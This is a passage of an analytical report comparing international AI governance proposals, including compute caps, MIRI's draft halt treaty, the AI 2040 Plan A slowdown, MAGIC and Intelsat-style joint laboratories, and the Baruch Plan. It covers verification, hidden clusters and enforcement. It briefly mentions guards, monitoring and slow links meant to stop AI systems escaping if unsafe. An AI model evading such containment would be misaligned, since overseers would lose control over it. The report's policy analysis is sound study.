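Under-reporting is a simpler way to evade a cap. The 2023 treaty relies on governments to declare where their chips are, and Aguirre's scheme would begin with developers' good-faith estimates every quarter. The low threshold for a compute licence in *A Narrow Path* makes the problem worse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a twelve-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment. They cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least as much power, and a regulator would have to find out which of these hold AI chips.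 Sales records help only partly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving the owners of 4.5 million unidentified.

### Regulators that serve their industry

A regulator may also know about a breach and do nothing. ControlAI's American version of the licensing plan tries to prevent this with a commission whose members serve staggered terms and are balanced between the two main parties. But it also suggests funding the regulator through fees from the companies it licenses, as is done for the US Food and Drug Administration, so refusing many licences might reduce the regulator's own budget.

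Licensing could also protect established firms from competition. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that rules Anthropic has proposed would mainly burden newcomers, because large developers already pay for the safety teams, lawyers and evaluators the rules would require. Licensing rules that favor established firms might still keep dangerous training runs below the compute cap. A regulator that overlooks violations by a national champion is a greater danger to the treaty.

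In 2025, ControlAI and the research organisation Apart Research invited outsiders to look for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson (2025) found the licensing framework inequitable and the incentives for states to sign too weak. Another entrant considered how the plan would work in China's political system and concluded that its independent regulators were unrealistic in a one-party state. Local officials might shield an AI company that brought their region growth and prestige. In the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling air-quality monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

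That example supports the worry about local officials, but it also suggests that Beijing can enforce a rule when it wants to. The harder problem is that it may stop wanting to, because the critic expects China's reasons for compliance to weaken as it learns to mass-produce advanced chips. The critic also says that the United States, which already has them, may be the bigger obstacle for now. *A Narrow Path* plans international institutions to keep the system from collapsing under such rivalry, but only in its second phase, after the national rules. The critic wants incentives against defection from the outset, and would require proof of competence and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with regulators inside party-led ministries and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

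### Ratings for the four caps

| Design | Highest power written in | Highest power needed if a capable state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap (2023) | Licensing | Force |
| A Narrow Path | Seizure, from companies | Force |
| Keep the Future Human | Seizure, by remote shutdown | Seizure if the state depends on locked chips; otherwise force |
| Compute Pause Button | Seizure | Seizure if the state depends on locked chips; otherwise force |

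The 2023 treaty requires states to report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action under its existing powers. The treaty adds no penalties of its own, and the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. A party can also withdraw on six months' notice.

*A Narrow Path* gets a higher rating because its regulators could take a company's assets, including its chips. That power works only while the government supports the regulator, so it would not stop a government that wanted superintelligence for itself.

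The two remaining designs both include export controls, which are sanctions, but their strongest power is disabling chips on another state's territory. This could be enough against a country that imports all its chips. It would fail against a country that makes its own chips without locks, or whose engineers can remove a lock that exists only in firmware. Other states would then need force to stop the training run.

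## Halts and slowdowns led by the United States and China

A limit on training does little unless the United States and China both keep to it, because most frontier development happens in those two countries. Two of the most detailed designs therefore begin with a deal between them and bring in other states afterwards. One would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The other would slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in 2040.

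The proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence built with today's methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set it out as a fifteen-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country can achieve a halt alone. By their estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself, and the next closest competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused without restraining anyone else.

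### The training ban in MIRI's draft

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and anyone may carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities. The draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. A developer therefore could not escape the limit by training with 8-bit numbers, as the 2023 text might allow.

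The treaty caps post-training, the further training a model gets after its basic version is built, at a lower level of 10²³ FLOP. This rule targets models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had built between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments could not stop people from using these models but could stop them from making large improvements.

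Companies could therefore keep selling their existing models, which the 2023 treaty would have forbidden. The signing date matters because the treaty would allow whatever models exist by then. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence through use alone. Models have improved a great deal since then. If the treaty allowed models that can do AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

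A government must submit the training code, the data and a compute estimate to get approval for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques from an approved list. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a run in California, whereas the compute caps leave most such decisions to national regulators. The treaty's technical body could also order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training. It could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ ceiling.

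Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move into a bigger facility, where their owners would use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster is therefore a poor way to break the main ban but a better way to break the post-training ban, since the same chips would pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

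Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about one of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite hard to find. For anything smaller, the treaty would depend on sales records, national police and informants.

At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow connections can run existing models but is of little use for training new ones. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

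*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), a survey by a non-specialist, concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. People would then lose much of the use of existing models that the draft tries to protect.

### The research ban

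A fixed ceiling on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A single advance can reduce it by more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, which the treaty's monitoring would miss.

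The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and methods for spreading a training run across many sites. The technical body would divide this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

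Each government would set penalties at home, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A wider definition would cover many more people, since about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

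### Remedies, and what would end the halt

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose rule changes. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other parties could make complaints and request inspections, but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

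Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another. Suppose Japan believes that Brazil has an undeclared cluster. Brazil has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Japan is not satisfied, it can go to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection, and Brazil must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call for one. If the Council finds a violation, it has four remedies:

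- require extra monitoring or further restrictions on AI activities
- require Brazil to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII include sabotage and military strikes

Article XI does not require the Council to try these measures in order, although Article XII treats force as a last resort. The draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a careless company could expose its country to the harshest measures. The United States and China would be less exposed, since either could veto a Council decision against itself.

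The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, has solved problems reliably for years and experts agree that its methods work. They also suggest strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Whether these conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, and the Council can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country could prolong the halt after the other had decided it was safe to go on.

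### Plan A, a slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published its plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Vice President JD Vance was among the readers of its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* is also a scenario rather than a treaty. It describes year by year what its six authors think governments should do, with details in supplements. Some of its numbers may change, because its authors were still updating the supplements in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

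In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The deal starts with control of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that chip makers would supply only licensed customers and both countries would send auditors to check. Investigators would trace existing chips through customer records, and the AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 per cent. The chips would then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country could audit the other's activities. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

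Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train models at these sites. The two governments would jointly raise a ceiling on the models' abilities. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Guards, monitoring and slow network connections would keep the systems from escaping if they turned out to be unsafe.

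Around 2040, once people were very sure that the AI systems were aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans would still make ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence would then restart, although according to Astral Codex Ten, people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems advised it.

The authors expect the deal to break down eventually, so they do not propose a longer pause. They also estimate that a secret project would need a little over a decade to become dangerous. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would bring dangerous AI within reach of an ordinary university computer.

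Plan A has no equivalent of MIRI's Executive Council. All AI research would be public, and *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main mechanism for deciding what the rules should be. Governments would see what every company was doing and negotiate from there. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this leaves the deal with no decision procedures. In a reply, the Plan A team accepts that nations would have to "muddle through" case by case, but maintains that this would still be much better than the present situation and invites better proposals. The scenario gives the two governments no way to settle disagreements, which matters most when they disagree about whether a new model is safe enough to justify raising the ceiling.

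### How Plan A deals with cheating

A government could cheat by hiding chips before the deal begins. According to the supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that started a year ahead could secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour.

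The AI Futures Project can tolerate so much hidden compute because it expects the leading companies to have far more by 2029. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for research, since monitors would notice. One reader asked what would prevent the secret team from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. The question points to a serious gap in the argument, because much better algorithms would make up for some of the missing compute.

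The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with open defection. Each side would place data centres where the other could reach them, for example Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that broke the deal could expect to lose those data centres.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some missiles would survive a first attack, so neither side gains much by striking early. A data centre would not survive, so a government that expected to lose its own might attack first, perhaps because of a false alarm. Friedman also points out that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. Destroying a data centre need not kill many people, which may make the threat more believable than a nuclear one, but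 might also make leaders too ready to carry it out.

### Why one design bans research and the other publishes it

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Training outside audited sites or beyond a shared ceiling on abilities |
| Duration | No end date, possibly decades | 2029 to about 2040, with a pause from the mid-2030s |
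| Research on general AI | Restricted, and partly prohibited | Public, with limits on better algorithms |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, case by case |

MIRI's proposal needs a research ban because its halt would be long. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after a decade a developer could match today's models with about 1/60,000 of the compute, and inspectors could not find every computer capable of that.

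Plan A proposes letting progress continue, but slowly enough for alignment research to keep up. Public research would let each government see that the other had no secret breakthrough, and would help dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no single one could dominate. But hidden projects could use the research too. Plan A would therefore slow the development of better algorithms and let AI improve mainly through additional chips, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects.

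Adding chips creates another danger, because if the deal collapsed, companies could quickly turn all the extra compute to the research that the deal had restrained. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls this compute "dry tinder". One alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and tolerate slower progress in algorithms. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

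Another participant wanted Plan A to punish researchers for sharing new methods, since publication has driven most progress in AI so far. The authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims. A further objection to secrecy was that if only Washington and Beijing knew an efficient recipe for superintelligence, either could use it without the other knowing.

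MIRI's draft has the same problem. It would keep dangerous methods from the public, but a researcher who discovered one by accident would report it to the technical body. That body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, the two governments best able to use the method.

The AI Futures Project considers the choice open. Its scenario includes a long halt, called Plan S, as an alternative, and one author wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

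### Lost benefits, surveillance and political will

Both designs would delay useful technology, but MIRI's would delay more of it. Scher and colleagues accept the delay, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis.

The AI Futures Project replies that its plan would hardly feel like a slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. These projections are much less certain than the delay. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay near 3 per cent a year.

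Critics also fear that governments would use these powers to control their citizens. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that readers of Plan A often raised this worry, and that several compared chip tracking to a "global panopticon". The blog's earlier post notes that only a few companies design or make AI chips and that similar controls already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the powers in their draft, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

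The reply about chips is convincing for chips, because few people own a data centre. It does not cover MIRI's research restrictions, under which officials could question scientists and follow their careers. Plan A avoids much of this intrusion, but it would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that several countries would monitor heavily.

The lack of political will is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders understand the danger, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. The AI Futures Project admits in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that its plan "probably won't happen". It expects support to grow as AI affects more of the world, but a later start would make secret projects more worrying.

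China's reasons to sign could also change. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Beijing would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Plan A's reply to the critique of the deal concedes that this argument weakens if China catches up, although the United States would then have more reason to want an agreement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that an American government frightened by AI would negotiate before trying something simpler, such as taking over the companies.

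President Trump rejected global control in September 2026, but that does not necessarily rule out a deal with Beijing alone, and researchers are preparing for one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could check each other's promises and where such checks would fall short. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would need far more access than either government has offered so far.

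### Ratings for the two designs

| Design | Highest power written in | Highest power needed if a capable state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Force | Force |
| Plan A | Force | Force |

MIRI's draft gets its rating from Article XII, which explicitly permits military action. Scher and colleagues say they wrote it this way because a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The two ratings match because the draft aims to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and a state with its own chips could ignore any milder measure.

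Plan A's mark for powers written into the treaty is less certain because the scenario has no treaty text to check. The mark is based on the threat to destroy the other side's data centres. Carrying out that threat would punish a government that broke the deal, but would not stop a training run at a hidden site on its territory. If the government refused to end the run, the other side would have to sabotage or attack that site.

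## Joint laboratories and the ban on outside development

Plan A would leave frontier training with existing companies under joint supervision. Other proposals would move it to a shared international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics centre near Geneva. Part of the appeal is that governments would build something together instead of policing one another, though whether they could avoid policing depends on what they want the laboratory to achieve.

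Supporters use the label "CERN for AI" for very different plans. The discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critique from mid-2026, cites a Simon Institute catalogue of fourteen proposals and three existing projects. Some would test models, some would secure computing power for Europe, and some would build frontier models jointly. The enforcement powers a laboratory needs depend mainly on whether it has to be the only one.

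### Laboratories that pool money and talent

CERN's members share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. CERN decides who may use its Large Hadron Collider, but it cannot forbid another country from building a bigger one. It does not need that power, because a rival collider would not stop CERN's own research or put anyone in danger.

Seven European countries followed the same logic when they launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Paris in early December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the non-profit laboratory will combine publicly funded computing time with €800 million that private partners have committed over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The founders want to rely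 less on American and Chinese providers, an aim they can pursue regardless of what those providers do.

In 2025, the think tank Centre for Future Generations proposed a far larger European institution than EFAI in *Building CERN for AI*. It would give leading researchers the resources and freedom to build AI systems that people can trust. Pataki and Reddel, in *EU needs a CERN moment*, put the cost at €30–35 billion. Despite its size, the institution would need no more power over outsiders than EFAI.

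It is less clear that such a laboratory would make the world safer. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that, unless other developers pause, a new laboratory would only add another developer, probably two or three generations behind the leaders. It might discover useful safety methods, but nobody else would have to adopt them. The politics also favour competition. At the close of the Paris conference, President Macron said Europeans had to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

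### Why a monopoly needs a ban

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC's researchers would start with GPT-4-level models and try to make them easier to understand and limit. They would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe, and would stop if they could not.

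A laboratory like this cannot leave outsiders alone, for reasons that build on one another:

1. Founding a joint laboratory does not remove the incentive to build elsewhere. Companies could still profit from their own models, and a government might join the laboratory while keeping a national project in case its partners cheated.
2. A rival that takes fewer precautions can move faster. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that unsafe systems will win in a competitive environment. They also concede that the safer designs they discuss could not compete with ordinary models trained on more compute.
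3. The laboratory would then have to drop some of its precautions or let others do the dangerous work first. To avoid both, its members have to forbid that work everywhere else.
4. The prohibition means little unless members can find out about a breach and respond to it.

Miotti and Wasil describe the same dependence in their companion paper on the 2023 compute cap, where the cap allows MAGIC to do its research without getting drawn into a race.

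Hausenloy and colleagues point to CERN and to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that thirty-five nations are building in France, as projects that already control a technology by concentrating resources in one place. The comparison is weak. ITER has no competitor of its size because no single nation could easily afford one, whereas about 1,000 H100s running for a month could reach the limit that MAGIC's members would impose on everyone else. The compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that perhaps thirty organisations could already gather enough chips to train a leading model. Cost would not keep those organisations out, so a legal ban would have to.

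### How three proposals write the ban

MAGIC's members would prohibit outside training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each government would order cloud companies to block larger runs, and members would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. However, cloud companies' tracking does not cover developers that train in their own data centres. For the longer term, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a directory of chips and tighter monitoring of the supply chain. Members would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules.

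The proposal leaves open whether the ban is politically feasible and what legal rules would enforce it. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development start by adopting national bans, then join them into a treaty. A state outside the group with enough chips of its own could continue advanced development.

Most members would accept the ban without seeing much of the research. Hausenloy and colleagues want wide participation in the moratorium but, for security, only a small, vetted group inside the laboratory. Other members would receive a share of the results, starting with narrow scientific work such as medical discoveries. A country with no AI industry has good reason to join on these terms because it gives up little, while a country that could build its own advanced models gives up much more.

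The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, by Tolga Bilge, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, sets a limit for the laboratory too. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would also study how to align AI systems with human aims. About 100 H100s could reach the lower limit in a month, and about 25,000 could reach the upper limit in the same time. The laboratory would have exclusive rights to a wide range of models, but the upper limit is only slightly above the estimated compute for GPT-4. If the treaty took effect today with these limits, the laboratory would have to train models with much less compute than companies already use.

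Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written for a Canadian think tank, sort AI by risk instead of compute:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Who may develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national law |
| Manageable | Licensed developers, under common international standards |
| Tolerable | Only the international joint laboratory |
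| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

A commission of scientists would assess the risks, and a council of governments would decide how much risk to accept. When the scientists disagreed, regulators would rely on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. The laboratory would need the council's authorisation for its most advanced work, and the expected global benefit would have to justify the risk.

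The scope of the laboratory's monopoly therefore depends on how AI develops. If progress is slow and safety methods improve, few systems will need to go to the laboratory. If AI advances quickly and nobody can control it reliably, the laboratory will take over much of frontier development and will itself refrain from developing the most powerful models. The restriction also covers use, so companies could not run a system in the "tolerable" category even if the laboratory had trained it.

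An international agency would monitor whether states complied and recommend a response to violations, and the council could apply sanctions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want to deny computing power to anyone outside the system who might build dangerous models. They plan to start with a core group of states but argue that the rules must eventually apply to all, since one country's dangerous AI system could harm everyone. They leave the questions of how to persuade states to join and how to enforce the rules on them for further research.

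A joint project and a prohibition can also come from separate institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines a development project led by the United States and its allies with two bodies, one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the other on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allied project would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Exclusivity depends most on the last step, because until then the monopoly would cover only the allies.

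### Whether incentives could replace the ban

A careful project might be able to compete with a careless one without a prohibition if it had far more money and chips, or if outsiders gained more from cooperating than from competing. The case for a prohibition assumes that the careless project would win. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests how a careful project might succeed. Intelsat, an international organisation, built and owned the first global satellite communications system. Forethought, a research organisation, considers it a better model than CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

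Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, although its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States would found "Intelsat for AGI" with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in the project and share its profits. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

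A lead of that size would not last long by itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a rival on that trend would match a threefold advantage in about nine months and a tenfold one in about eighteen. Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months at a critical point could be extremely valuable, and the lead could allow one. But a careless rival would still reach the same capability later, unless the project used its advantage to prevent this. The bigger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, a drawback Forethought accepts in exchange for more control.

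Shared benefits would give non-members a reason to refrain from frontier training. Those that refrained would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries in good standing would also divide 10 per cent of the project's equity, half equally and half by population. With about 17 per cent of the world's people, China would receive roughly 0.9 per cent if every country qualified. It could buy more by joining, but a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of world power would probably want more than a small shareholding.

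Controlling chip sales would put more pressure on a state that still wanted to compete. Members could buy frontier chips, and suppliers would agree not to sell them to countries not in good standing. This sanction works only if the suppliers cooperate. Forethought leaves Taiwan, the home of TSMC, out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join, so the founders would depend on a supplier that had no founding vote.

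Even with these incentives, Forethought's proposal still bans members from training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. Members must also accept oversight to show that an approved model cannot automate much of AI research. A non-member stays in good standing only if it has "verifiably" kept to the same limit, which requires monitoring. Otherwise it loses all AI-related trade. The incentives might reduce the number of violations, but someone still has to define violations, look for them and respond.

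*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China, the two leading rivals, back the same laboratory. If both owned the best model, each would gain less from beating the other. This addresses the competition that matters most, but each government would still want to know that the other had no second laboratory.

### The dangers of concentrating AI in one place

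A ban on outside development leaves one organisation with capabilities that nobody else may develop. A reader of *International treaty for global compute caps*, the online discussion of the 2023 cap, opposed any exemption for MAGIC, arguing that if the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international body would be as likely to cause a disaster as a company or an army. This objection is strongest against a laboratory with no limit of its own. MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove a model safe, but its own staff and members would judge the proof. Bilge's upper limit and the "unacceptable" category of Cass-Beggs and colleagues would constrain the laboratory more firmly.

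A single site would also attract spies and thieves. Hausenloy and colleagues would disconnect MAGIC from the internet, divide its researchers into separate groups, monitor their lifestyles and threaten leakers with prison. The secrecy would protect research methods as well as finished models. If MAGIC learned how to get the same performance from smaller models and the method leaked, outside developers could apply it to the largest models, which could make the ban harder to enforce. Centralisation might also slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches, so Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure.

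Whoever runs the only advanced laboratory could also use it against everyone else. Forethought regards this as a serious risk and tries to limit American control of the project it proposes. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or declaring that a country is no longer in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The same rule applies to enforcement, so the United States could block any measure against itself.

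Physical controls are meant to make up for this. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the founders would also encrypt the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) and each keep a part, so that nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of them agreed. A determined American government might remove the switches from data centres on its own soil. Splitting the weights could still prevent it from using the model, unless it had made a complete copy while the model was running.

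Given these difficulties, *A CERN for AI is a distraction* prefers a treaty that sets limits now, followed by an inspectorate. It would support merging the leading companies into one project as part of a credible pause, but does not expect their chief executives to agree. Governments could adopt the treaty plan without settling who would own the world's most powerful AI. However, they would lose the shared benefits that might attract other states, and would still have to decide who could resume the work after a ban ended.

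### Ratings for the joint laboratories

| Design | Highest power written in | Highest power needed if a capable state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Lab | None | None |
| MAGIC | Sanctions | Force |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Licensing | Force |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' joint laboratory | Sanctions | Force |
| Intelsat for AGI | Seizure, of the project's own computing; sanctions against outsiders | Sanctions for a temporary lead; force for a lasting monopoly |

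EFAI has no rule that an outside state could break. Bilge's treaty is rated "licensing" because its thresholds reserve a range of training runs for one laboratory, which amounts to a licence with a single holder. MAGIC and the joint laboratory proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues add sanctions, but neither could stop a state that already had the chips it needed and was willing to lose trade.

Intelsat for AGI has an unusual rating because its strongest power applies to its own members. The kill switches let the founders disable data centres in the United States, but not computers in countries that never joined. Denying chips to rivals may be enough if the founders only want time to develop AGI carefully before others catch up. But if they want to make sure that no one else ever builds it, they face the same choice as MAGIC's members when a well-equipped state refuses to stop.

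## A world authority or a single global decision-maker

MAGIC and the other joint laboratories depend on member governments to stop anyone from developing advanced AI outside them. A few designs would instead create an authority that could overrule any government, at least on dangerous technology. The best-known early plan of this kind was for nuclear energy, and some people who want to control AI have returned to it.

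### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an International Atomic Development Authority to a new UN commission. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. According to the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, the Authority would:

- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest
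- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control
- hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives
- send its inspectors freely into every country

Once this system was working and states had agreed on penalties, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easier. The idea came from a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee considered inspections insufficient by themselves. Inspectors at a government-run enrichment plant would have to work out whether the uranium was going into reactors or bombs. But if only the Authority could run such plants, a government would break the rules just by having one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out.

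Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch proposed removing that veto in atomic matters because there would be no time for debate. The Authority would have plants in several countries, and a government that seized one might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The twelve-month figure was an early estimate of what AI treaty drafters call breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability.

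The speech left states to decide the penalties, which Zaidi and Dafoe note could have included atomic attack. They also think the veto probably had no strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

### Why it failed

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, keep the veto, and leave penalties to each country's own law. Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States almost at once, while Baruch's began with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to disclose both, and the United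 States could still have walked away afterward.

A better timetable might not have helped, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have revealed where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have satisfied one government without seeming to threaten the other's survival.

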